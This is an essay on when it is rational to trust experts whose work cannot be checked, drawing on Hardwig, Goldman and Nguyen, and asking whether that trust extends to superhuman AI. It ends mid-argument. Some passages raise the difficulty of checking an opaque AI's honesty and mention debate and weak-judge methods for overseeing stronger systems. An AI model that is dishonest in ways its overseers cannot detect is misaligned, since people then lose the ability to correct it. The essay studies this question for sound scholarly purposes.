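# Trust in Experts Whose Work Cannot Be Checked, as a Precedent for Superhuman AI

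## The argument from trust in human experts

Epistemic dependence is having good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it. A layperson (anyone without the training to judge a question in a given field) takes a doctor's word about a drug and an engineer's word about a bridge. Every expert is a layperson in most other fields, so this dependence is ordinary. Philosophers who study it ask when it is reasonable. Some of them, and some people who build AI, now ask whether it could also be reasonable to depend on a superhuman system, meaning an AI system that outperforms every human expert in a given domain.

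Take a woman whose surgeon tells her that the shadow on her scan is an early tumour of the pancreas and that he ought to remove it. She cannot read the scan. She does not know the survival figures, or how well they fit someone of her age, and she has no means of telling a good surgeon from a confident one. She signs the consent form anyway, and hardly anyone would call her irrational for it. The argument from trust in human experts starts from cases like hers:

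1. A person can rationally rely on an expert whose work she cannot check.
2. A superhuman AI system would be an expert whose work we cannot check.
3. So our inability to check the work of a superhuman system is no bar to relying on it.

The conclusion is only that "we can't check it" is not, by itself, enough reason to refuse a system. Someone can accept this and still refuse a particular system because it makes too many mistakes or because its maker has bad incentives. But there is a gap between the premises, because it is the patient who cannot check the surgeon, whereas nobody, surgeons included, can check the superhuman system. Whether that difference matters depends on what exactly the patient cannot check and who could check it for her.

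### What the patient cannot check

The patient cannot check four things. The first is the surgeon's claim that the shadow on her scan is a tumour and that removing it will prolong her life. The second is his reasoning from the scan and the medical literature to his advice. The third is his competence, meaning how often he is right about such cases and how well he operates. The fourth is his honesty, meaning whether he is telling her what he believes and recommending what is best for her rather than for the hospital's finances.

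People often use the word "trust" to cover both competence and honesty, but an expert can easily have one without the other. A skilled surgeon may recommend an operation for the money, and an honest one may be bad at surgery. *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, a review of the philosophical literature by Baghramian and Caprioglio Panizza, describes non-experts as choosing advisers they expect to be both able and willing to do the job. It also cites the philosopher Annette Baier's observation that we feel betrayed when a person breaks our trust, but disappointed when something we merely relied on fails.

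Other experts can check all four. A second radiologist can read the same scan, and a pathologist can examine the removed tissue under a microscope to see whether it was a tumour. Colleagues at a case conference can hear the surgeon's reasoning and object to it. Examiners have vouched for his competence by granting him a credential (a degree, licence or certificate by which qualified judges vouch for someone's competence), and his hospital can look up his track record, the past answers whose correctness has since become known. His honesty is harder to check, though a colleague who reads his files may notice that he operates on patients whom others would leave alone. These people make up his peer community, the other experts in a field, who can check, criticise and correct one another. The patient does none of this herself, but relies on others having done it, or on their being likely enough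 to do it that the surgeon takes care.

A superhuman system in the surgeon's place might recommend operating where the specialists would wait, and they could not settle the matter by looking again. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system is right on 95 of 100 such yes-or-no questions and the best specialist on 90, and that they disagree on nine. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the system must be right in seven and the specialist in two. Whatever the figures, the more accurate party on yes-or-no questions is always right in most of the disagreements. A specialist who overrules the system is therefore usually wrong. Two of her nine objections are good, but she cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

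The reasoning may be just as hard to check. Many AI systems are opaque. A system or person is opaque when nobody can inspect or follow how they get from question to answer. Even if a system wrote out every step, the steps might be too hard for anyone to follow. An ordinary surgeon's colleagues can examine both the claim and the reasoning, but everyone may be unable to examine either when the adviser is superhuman.

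This needs two qualifications. Sometimes there is outcome feedback, meaning that results eventually show whether advice was right. A pathologist can examine the tissue removed in an operation, for example, whoever recommended the surgery. And some answers are far easier to check than to find. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formally written proof, can check a proof that no person could have found. Where neither kind of check is available, people have to rely on the adviser's competence and honesty. They can estimate its competence from its record on other questions. Its honesty is more worrying, because the colleague who caught the overeager surgeon did so by following his work, and people could not follow a superhuman AI's work in the same way.

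### Who has drawn the comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared trusting AI to trusting people on 30 May 2024, when Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video link from Geneva. Altman had just conceded that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside a model. Thompson asked whether that was an argument against releasing more powerful models. "We don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level," Altman answered, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Yet we know that people can follow rules, he said, and we can ask them to explain why they think something. Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* gives the same wording. That month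 he had also told Harvard Magazine (2024) that he doubted whether asking what every artificial neuron does was the right question.

Altman is right that nobody demands a map of a surgeon's brain. Colleagues judge a surgeon by looking at the scan, the case he makes from it, and what happened to his earlier patients. Altman's comparison therefore answers one very strict demand, but it leaves open whether anything can check an AI the way those colleagues check a surgeon. He suggested two candidates, explanations and observed behaviour. Explanations work between people partly because the listener thinks in much the same way as the speaker and can tell when a story is inconsistent. But later in the same interview, Altman called it a mistake to assume that AI systems are human-like in their thinking, and said he tried to regard them as "an alien intelligence". If so, their explanations deserve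 less trust than a surgeon's, and we have to rely mostly on their track record.

On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was a black-box AI that could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate, and the other was a human with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

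The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates argued in a reply, *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021), that the choice is a false one, since the patient could have a human surgeon with AI support. He also argued that a rational patient would not decide on an average without knowing how it was obtained. An example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the point about averages. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are standard cases and 200 are unusual. An AI surgeon that cures 98% of the standard cases and 58% of the unusual ones cures 784 plus 116 patients, or 90% overall. A human surgeon who cures 80% of both groups has a lower overall rate, but the 200 unusual patients would each have a better chance with the human. Baeza-Yates added that patients can ask around about a human surgeon's experience, while makers of AI systems seldom publish how errors vary with the difficulty of the case.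 He still thought the AI surgeon should probably be legal, under strict rules that include a warning about when not to use it, like the warnings on drug labels.

His objection is sound, but better statistics would answer it. Even with better statistics, Hinton's example would still depend on someone counting the cures. People with no idea how the AI surgeon works can count how many cancer patients recover, so they can eventually check the claim even though they can't check the reasoning behind it. The same is true of another of Hinton's illustrations. University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes his point that a person and a neural network can both read a handwritten number without being able to explain how they did it, but anyone who can read can see whether they got it right.

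Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understood. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that the action of lithium, a mood stabiliser, remains uncertain after half a century of use. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) discusses his examples and grants that they seem to justify relying on a dependable AI in the same way. It then objects that patients want a say in their own treatment, that having a say requires reasons, and that the workings of a black box can hardly count as reasons if nobody can follow or evaluate them. This is a serious point about who gets to decide, but it would hold even if the black box were always right, so it does little to settle whether to believe the outputs.

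Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass medical practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a *prima facie* obligation (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) to align their verdicts with the machine's, even if it is a black box. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decision-making also has many transparency problems, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises, that opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones and that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision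 making*, also reject it, defending a double standard and specifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be held to a higher standard.

Hill's second premise looks like the weaker one. Two decision makers can be equally opaque while the grounds for trusting them differ. For example, a judge's mind may be as opaque as any algorithm, but a court of appeal can still review the judge's rulings.

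### The reply from other people's checks

The same reply applies to the argument as a whole. The patient's trust is reasonable because other people check the surgeon. Baghramian and Caprioglio Panizza, writing about experts who advise governments, list safeguards meant to deal with mistaken, dishonest or biased experts, such as adequate training, professional vigilance, public monitoring, rigorous review and political independence. Without these, a patient would be foolish to let a stranger operate on her pancreas because he sounded sure of himself. On this view, the first premise is true only of experts who work among other experts, and a superhuman system has no human peers.

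In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that AI systems also lack the signs of failure that human experts show. He accepts that some AI systems may count as epistemic authorities, sources in a much better position than the user to get at the truth, and he notes that their opacity to users resembles the distance between expert and layperson. But human experts hesitate, contradict themselves and depart from the known methods of their field, and observers can notice this. AI systems, he argues, do not show self-doubt or lay their reasoning open, so a user may mistake a good statistical record for infallibility. This argument fits an image classifier that returns only a verdict better than it fits a chatbot, which can hedge and set out steps at length. People would have to test whether those hedges and steps are any guide to the chatbot's errors.

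A defender of the argument can reply that patients never see the checks on their doctors, but infer them from a framed certificate and a clean hospital. A future patient could infer as much from a published trial of the AI system, run by people who could count its results but not follow its reasoning. This is a fair reply, and it shifts the dispute from whether checks are necessary to which checks can work without a human who understands the AI's answer. Counting results doesn't require that understanding, but peer criticism of the reasoning seems to.

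How pressing this is depends on where AI has pulled ahead. By autumn 2026 it had surpassed the best humans on some problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too long for any human to check. It had also surpassed them in some programming, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). It had not done so in work that depends on judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had models design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work and concluded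 that they could not yet automate it (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Altman's statement on 2 November that AI is now generally smarter than the best scientists, reported in Jawa Pos' *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026), is much broader than these results.

Mathematics and coding are also fields in which a program can check many answers automatically, and Newsroom America passes on the explanation that this is what made them suitable for training by trial and reward. So the clearest superhuman performance so far has come where the claim stays open to a mechanical check. The difficult case for the argument, an adviser better than every human on questions that nobody can mark, is still mostly ahead. (It would also be hard to recognise. Without marked answers, how would anyone establish that the system was better?)

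### How the evidence bears on the argument

Whether and when the patient is right to trust her surgeon is a philosophical question, mainly for the theory of testimony, which studies what people tell us as a reason for belief. John Hardwig's account of epistemic dependence is the usual starting point. If he and his successors are right that a layperson needs only good reason to think the expert knows, the first premise needs little support. If she also needs the expert to be backed by a working community of peers, the first premise holds only for experts who have one, and the argument does not extend to a superhuman system without peers.

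Computer scientists have proved that under certain conditions a weak checker can test an assertion by a far stronger party. If those conditions held, humans could check a superhuman system's assertions, which otherwise seems impossible. Researchers have tried the same approach in laboratory experiments with less precisely defined questions. In these experiments, a weak judge (a person or a less capable model) assesses an AI adviser's case. Some experiments use debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge.

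Field studies of human experts test the reply. Economists have studied credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. These are the closest everyday parallel to an adviser whose claims the client cannot check. Other researchers have measured how much credentials and peer review detect. If these safeguards catch a great deal, an AI system without them lacks something important. If they catch little, a defender can say that people manage without effective safeguards. A sceptic can say instead that trust in human experts was never as well founded as the first premise implies.

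Finally, people already use opaque systems in games, science and medicine. The record of that use can show whether users learned when to defer to a system and when not to, and what it took for them to discover that one was wrong.

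## How belief in an expert one cannot check is justified

If someone asks the patient why she believes she has a tumour, she can only say that her surgeon told her so, because she cannot point to anything on the scan. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that testimony of this kind is often the best reason a person can have for a belief, though Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself makes it sound like a poor one. He opened with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them.

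### Reasons to believe that someone else has reasons

By evidence Hardwig means anything that counts towards establishing that a claim is true. The surgeon's evidence that the shadow is a tumour is the scan and what he knows about such shadows. The patient has no such evidence, but she may have good reason to believe that the surgeon does, because she has good reason to believe that he has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig thinks this gives her a good reason to believe the claim itself. He calls it a very odd kind of reason, because the case for a tumour is no stronger after she learns that the surgeon has evidence. If she relies on a friend who relies on the surgeon, the chain still has to end with somebody who has looked at the scan.

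This last point is open to dispute. A patient who learns that a reliable surgeon sees a tumour should think it more likely that she has one, and many people would call anything that rightly has that effect evidence. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied in a footnote that most of his argument still holds if we grant that the patient's reasons depend on the surgeon's.

Hardwig then makes the layperson's position as weak as he can. She has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it, and perhaps could never become so. She cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig puts himself in this position with respect to relativity, since he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus. He still holds that the layperson's belief can be rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. He adds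 that people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

This is a good argument that some such beliefs are rational, but it does not tell us which. A man who believes a quack because the waiting room is smart also lacks the evidence and thinks somebody else has it. To distinguish him from the patient, we need to know what counts as a good reason for a layperson to think someone is an expert. Hardwig does not say enough about this. He thinks a layperson who asks the right questions can spot only the more obvious quacks, and has to ask other experts about the rest. For example, if her doctor sends her to a cardiologist, she can ask other physicians in town about the local cardiologists. Hardwig admits that this extends her dependence on experts without ending it.

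This leads Hardwig to his best-known conclusion, that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, whether or not that person turns out to be right. Where such inquiry helps at all, the expert is less likely to be mistaken than someone who has not done it. A layperson who accepts that the surgeon is an expert and still prefers her own opinion is therefore choosing the less reliable one. She may raise objections, and a good one may persuade the surgeon, but he and his colleagues have to judge whether it is good because only they understand the methods involved. She may have to accept that her objection fails even though it still seems right to her. Hardwig adds in another footnote that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on her problem and then diagnose herself.

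Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such accusations matter much more when a layperson makes them than when another expert does. He says biased or dishonest peers "will be found out" because other experts can test the merits of their arguments. When the experts themselves are divided, the layperson should suspend belief or accept that she is choosing on a basis that is not rational.

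That remark matters for the argument from trust in human experts. In Hardwig's formula, the layperson needs only a good reason to believe that the expert has done the inquiry. In practice she gets most of that reason from other experts, and she can worry less about bad faith if those experts are likely to expose it. His account therefore depends heavily on the peer community, which his formula does not mention.

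### A physics paper with 99 authors

Hardwig uses his main example to argue that scientists depend on others in this way even within their own science. The example is a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, three and a half pages long with 99 authors, which reports how often a beam of high-energy light produces "charmed" particles, a short-lived kind. One of the authors, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how they had done the work. The equipment took about 50 person-years to make and improve, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five groups by region to go through more than two million pictures and measure 300,000 promising events. They found 47 charm events and calculated the result from the 37 that passed all their checks. One of the groups, which handled about a third of the data, spent 60 person-years on its share.

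No single person could have done all this. Even if a lone physicist lived long enough to finish, the result would have been obsolete well before then, since Bugg expected a better technique within about three years. Each author was an expert on one part of the work and a layperson about most of the rest. Many would not know how a given number in the paper was arrived at. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made any changes to the theory that the result called for, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

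Hardwig reduces the situation to a pattern with five people:

- A knows one fact, *m*, and B knows another, *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true then so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o* are true then so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Suppose that nobody can establish *p* in any other way. D and E have never seen the evidence for *m* or *n*, A and B do not know that their facts lead to *p*, and C has only half of the argument. If nobody in this case knows *p*, then much of modern science is not knowledge, which Hardwig finds hard to accept. He leaves two alternatives. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of A to E knows *p* although no member does.

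The choice between these matters little to someone deciding whom to believe, because both make the result depend on every link. If A has made up *m*, nobody has good grounds for *p*, and D and E may have no way to find out. Hardwig describes the horror that spreads through a scientific community when somebody uncovers a fraud. He thinks it spreads because each researcher has to face how much of his own work rests on work he has not verified.

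### Trust in the expert's character

Hardwig took up that worry in a second paper in 1991. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) quotes and reconstructs its argument. A scientist who relies on a colleague's result needs the colleague to be trustworthy, which for Hardwig means that she reports her beliefs truthfully, competently and conscientiously. Of these, only competence is a matter of skill. A brilliant experimenter who invents her data, or is too careless to recheck it, gives her colleagues no good reason to believe her results.

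Hardwig considers whether a scientist could have evidence that his colleague is trustworthy, instead of simply having to trust her, and finds the possible sources of evidence inadequate. Researchers often have no first-hand knowledge of the character of someone in a distant speciality. Self-interest does not guarantee honesty, because cheats are caught too rarely and the same people deal with each other too few times. The safeguards in the regulation of science do not seem to detect or prevent fraud effectively. In peer review, for example, a referee reads what the authors chose to write down and normally takes their word that they did what they describe, so the review relies on the honesty it would have to establish. How much reviewers do catch can be measured, however. Hardwig concludes that scientists have to trust their colleagues' character as well as their skill.

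Kappel notes that Alvin Goldman, among others, has thought Hardwig too pessimistic about the evidence scientists have of one another's reliability. *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002) also objects that a scientist's credibility may not reliably reflect her trustworthiness, and that Hardwig overlooks how communities help guarantee that scientific testimony is trustworthy. The first objection matters for laypeople too. If colleagues believe some people too readily and others not readily enough, a layperson who relies on someone's standing in the field will make the same mistake.

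Kappel raises a puzzle about the role of trust in Hardwig's account, which relies on the principle that if one person knows that another knows something, the first knows it too. Kappel points out that this is nearly trivial, because whatever anyone knows is true, and the first person can work that out. The principle also has little to do with trust, since somebody who knows that his colleague is reliable doesn't need to trust her. The interesting case is a collaboration whose members lack enough evidence of one another's reliability, and Kappel asks whether they could still know their joint conclusion.

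He answers that they could, on certain conditions. He treats trust as a disposition to accept what someone says, which works rather like eyesight or memory. Trust can produce knowledge if the source is in fact trustworthy, if the disposition tends to pick out trustworthy sources, and if the person would notice strong signs that something was wrong. This rests on process reliabilism, a contested theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. But the theory fits the patient rather well. She may be unable to tell a good surgeon from a bad one, but if a licensing board has already removed the bad ones, she will mostly trust good ones, even if she doesn't know the board exists. It also follows that if nobody removed the bad surgeons, she could be just as confident and no longer be justified.

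### How far to defer

Deference means giving an expert's view more weight than one's own assessment, up to replacing it. Hardwig already supports a great deal of deference by laypeople, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski supports more. She holds that an authority's view replaces one's own reasons about a question, rather than being weighed against them. Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves no defence against absurd advice, because a person needs her own reasons to recognise the advice as absurd, and she has set them aside.

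In ordinary disagreements, it makes little difference whether a person weighs the expert's view against her own or lets it replace hers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, that his patient's hunches are right 60% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. The doctor says yes and she would have said no. If she lets his view replace hers, she is 90% sure of yes. If she weighs the two, his answer puts the odds of yes at 9 to 1 and her hunch divides them by 1.5, leaving 6 to 1, or about 86%, so she still follows him.

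Suppose the doctor now tells her that it is safe to drink a whole bottle of cough medicine at once. Going by the leaflet and common sense, she would have put the chance of that at one in a thousand. His word multiplies the odds by nine, raising the chance to just under 1%. He has probably misheard her or is thinking of a different bottle. If his word replaces her own reasons, however, she should be 90% sure that it is safe. He surely makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, but even if he were wrong only once in a hundred of them, the chance would be about 9%, which is still too low for her to drink the bottle.

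A defender of replacement can answer that the patient sets aside only her reasons about the medicine. She keeps her reasons for thinking the doctor is an authority, and absurd advice counts against those. This seems right, but I doubt it rescues the position, because she has to use what she knows about the medicine to see that the advice is absurd.

Lackey's objection also has a limit. Much of what physicists say sounds absurd to people who have not studied physics, and a layperson who overruled experts whenever they sounded absurd would reject much that is true. Her sense of absurdity is useful only on subjects she knows something about, and she knows a little about doses of cough medicine but nothing about spacetime. So it seems better to weigh the expert's word against her own reasons, judging honestly how good those reasons are. In most technical matters, this will come very close to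 full deference. It also fits Kappel's requirement that a trusting person stay alert to signs of trouble.

### Goldman's answer to blind trust

Hardwig described knowledge that rests on trust as "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took this to suggest that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert, and argued that she sometimes can. He also objected to the view of philosophers such as Tyler Burge that a person may accept whatever someone tells her unless she has a stronger reason not to. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. You may be entitled to believe him, but then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. What you learn about a speaker can greatly affect whether you should believe him.

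A general entitlement to believe people also doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, the case Goldman examines. If the patient's surgeon wants to operate and a second specialist wants to wait, the patient cannot believe both. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use to choose between them: the arguments each gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

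The experts' arguments give the patient little direct help. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot assess its truth for herself, and exoteric if she can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the patient will also find it hard to judge how well they support the conclusion. But she can learn something indirectly, because if the second specialist answers every point the surgeon makes, and the surgeon never manages to answer the specialist's, the specialist probably knows more. The patient then has a reason to think one expert has better reasons, even though she doesn't share the reasons of either. Hardwig neglected reasons of this sort. Goldman warns that they need careful handling, because quick and fluent answers may come from practice in debating rather than mastery of the subject. Where people pay well for a convincing manner, as they do for expert witnesses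 in court, the manner becomes a poor guide.

In Goldman's view, credentials are a form of agreement. Examiners certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods and accepts the propositions that they regard as fundamental. A patient can therefore learn from a diploma that other members of the field think the surgeon competent by the field's standards, but not whether those standards are good.

An expert's interests and biases are often the easiest things for a layperson to find out about. If two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, she should trust the other more, unless she has further evidence. Interests also distort honest opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug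 companies. Companies may tend to pay for analyses of drugs that already look like good value, which could explain some of the gap. Comparing the two experts' interests does not help when a whole field shares a bias. Researchers who compete for funds with neighbouring fields may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and then the layperson learns very little from their agreement.

### Counting experts

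Goldman argues that an outsider should give weight to the number of experts on each side only so far as those experts are independent. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a follower's agreement gives the outsider no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Call the claim *H*. When a layperson learns that an expert *X* believes *H*, she should multiply the odds of *H* by

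P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is false).

When she learns that *Y* believes it as well, she should multiply again, by

P(*Y* believes *H*, if *X* does and *H* is true) / P(*Y* believes *H*, if *X* does and *H* is false).

If *Y* is a follower of *X*, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same holds for someone who agrees with *X* only 40% of the time, if he is just as likely to agree when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

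Suppose that each expert is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If one expert says yes, the odds of yes rise from even to 4 to 1 (0.8/0.2), a probability of 80%.

| Who says yes | Odds of yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent experts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three independent experts | 64 to 1 | 98% |
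| One expert and any number of followers | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One expert, and a colleague who copies him half the time and otherwise judges independently | 6 to 1 | 86% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If a guru and nine followers say yes and two independent experts say no, the odds are 16 to 4 in favour of no, or 80% again, although the vote was ten to two for yes. Goldman's own example is creationism. He would not think a layperson warranted in believing creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary ones, partly because he assumes that the creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

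Goldman describes two ways in which experts who agree may be independent. They may have reached their opinions by separate routes, as two eyewitnesses do, or two laboratories that run different experiments. Or one of them may have started from the other's reasons, looked hard for flaws, and found that the reasons held up. This expert is not merely following the other, because he would have dissented if he had found a serious flaw. Agreement within a critical peer community is informative for this reason, so a layperson who has reason to think that scientists do criticise one another may give some weight to the number who agree.

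We can't assume, though, that experts are independent whenever we have no evidence against it. The philosopher John Pollock suggested a rule like this to Goldman, who replied that two people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. Two surgeons who learned from the same textbook will both repeat its errors. The table assumes that somebody knows how the experts formed their opinions, but the patient usually has only a vague idea.

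### Questions that open up later

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. At first she seems unable to use them, because to know how often an expert has been right she would need to know the right answers, and then she would hardly need the expert.

Laypeople can sometimes check an expert's record because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the prediction of an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Laypeople today can only guess whether it is true, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to see. If somebody keeps making statements that laypeople cannot assess at the time, and they keep discovering later that the statements were true, then she evidently has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they don't understand what it is. The same goes for a mechanic who says which repair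 will get a car running and a doctor who says which drug will relieve an illness. These questions have thousands of possible answers, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a long run of successes.

Some results are harder to judge than a predicted eclipse. Many patients get better whatever their doctor does, so a recovery counts in the doctor's favour only if his patients recover more often or faster than others. Goldman mentions this in passing, saying that the treated system should return to normal "faster than untreated systems do". The comparison is easy for a car that will not start. For a cancer whose patients often survive some years without treatment, somebody has to follow many cases, and the layperson then depends on whoever followed them.

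Once laypeople have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend their trust to others. Verified experts can vouch for colleagues and train new experts, who can reasonably be expected to have acquired much of the same skill. Hardwig's layperson can only check one expert by asking another, without end, but Goldman's can end the chain with something they observe, such as an eclipse that arrived on time or a car that started. This makes track records the most basic of the five sources. Agreement and credentials are worth something because the field has produced results that outsiders could see for themselves, whereas a track record would still be evidence if the expert had no peers at all.

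Goldman acknowledges the limits of judging experts by their track records. A juror who hears two expert witnesses has no opportunity to look up how often each has been right, and laypeople in many other disputes will be no better placed. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Fields with no test for outsiders

What if a field never produces a result that outsiders can recognise? The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sorts fields by this question. In what he calls obvious fields an ordinary adult can recognise success. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. No passenger could assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely fall down, so passengers have reason to trust the profession as a whole, and with it the licences that it grants. In subtle fields there is no such test. Nguyen's candidates include abstract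 expressionist painting, particle physics and number theory, where he says that he could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. (For proofs in a formal language, a proof checker now supplies a test of sorts.)

A subtle field may be linked to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works or a bomb explodes, so a layperson has an indirect reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen takes this idea from Philip Kitcher, who calls it indirect calibration. A field with neither a test nor such a link is a cognitive island, where only experts can identify other experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely cases, and he suspects philosophy is one too.

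Michael Cholbi had argued that expert advice on morality is useless because those who need it cannot tell who is good at giving it, and those who can tell do not need it. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice or a perfect expert, and that people with some skill still seek advice, as musicians often do from other musicians. Most people who want moral advice have some moral sense and know that it has gaps. Someone who is good at most moral questions but obtuse about one kind can find a friend who agrees with her on the questions she understands, and then rely on that friend where she is weak.

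That reply raises a problem. If a person recognises good judges by their agreement with her, she would have to count every disagreement against the other person, so it seems she could never recognise someone better than herself. Nguyen answers that she can look at how agreement comes about. He describes an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments against a student's considered views. The student thinks each argument through, usually finds it better than his own, and changes his mind. Since the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, the student has a reason to rank the adviser above himself. This seems to me the most useful of Nguyen's cases, because it shows how someone can identify a superior without an outside test. But it works only while the student can follow the arguments once he has heard them, since otherwise he could not tell a superior from someone talking nonsense.

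Even where the method works, it can make flawed judgment worse. A person with decent moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who improve it, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will choose advisers who make him worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that people can end up in one without being lazy or dishonest, because a flaw in their judgment affects whom they trust. So people with bad judgment cannot rely on experts on a cognitive island to correct it. These experts also cannot easily settle a dispute, since people who disagree about the question will also disagree about who the experts are.

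### Whether laypeople can apply the tests

Few fields are perfect islands, but many may be closer to one than they look from outside. Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that every academic discipline is at least subtle, because one has to belong to it to apply its standards. Millgram's example is a university dean who has to approve a hire in another field. The dean depends on the department's recommendation, and the department often counts the candidate's peer-reviewed publications instead of judging the work itself, which leaves the judgment to specialists in the candidate's subfield. If a dean, who is educated and has good access to experts and a strong interest in choosing well, cannot apply the tests himself, a patient with a week to decide about an operation probably cannot either.

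High finance before the mortgage crash is another of Millgram's examples. The field had an outside test, since the loans would eventually be repaid or default, but outsiders found it very hard to check anything before the defaults. Nguyen suggests calling such a field a cognitive swamp. Until the results come in, it looks the same as a healthy field, and outsiders have little to go on besides the experts' credentials and their agreement with one another.

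Credentials can mislead for a long time. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, although their profession valued credentials highly. If Dawes was right, patients who followed Hardwig's advice to ask other professionals and defer to the one with the best reputation were relying on skills the profession had not shown it had. Hardwig reassured laypeople that even if they pick a lesser expert over a greater one, they still get a better opinion than their own. That is true in a field with real expertise, but a layperson can find out whether a field has it only if somebody has compared its advice with what happened afterwards.

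## Whether that justification carries over to an AI system

Hardwig's patient has good reason to believe her surgeon because he has done an inquiry that she has not. If an AI system reads the scan and recommends the operation instead, then on most philosophical accounts it has not testified, because testimony requires a speaker who intends to communicate, and present AI systems probably have no such intentions. Some philosophers respond by changing the concepts. Rico Hauswald, for example, analyses epistemic authority so that AI systems can count as authorities. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that this helps much. He proposes treating the system as if it were a human witness, in the way a scientist uses a model, and asking which of the witness's relevant features it shares.

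That seems the right procedure, since the patient wants to know whether what justified believing the surgeon also justifies believing a machine, not what the word "testimony" covers. Some philosophers think the justification is that a person answers for the claim, and others that the adviser is usually right.

### Somebody to answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from collaborations like the one behind Hardwig's physics paper. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

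1. Scientists depend on work they cannot check, and this is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust whoever is responsible for it.
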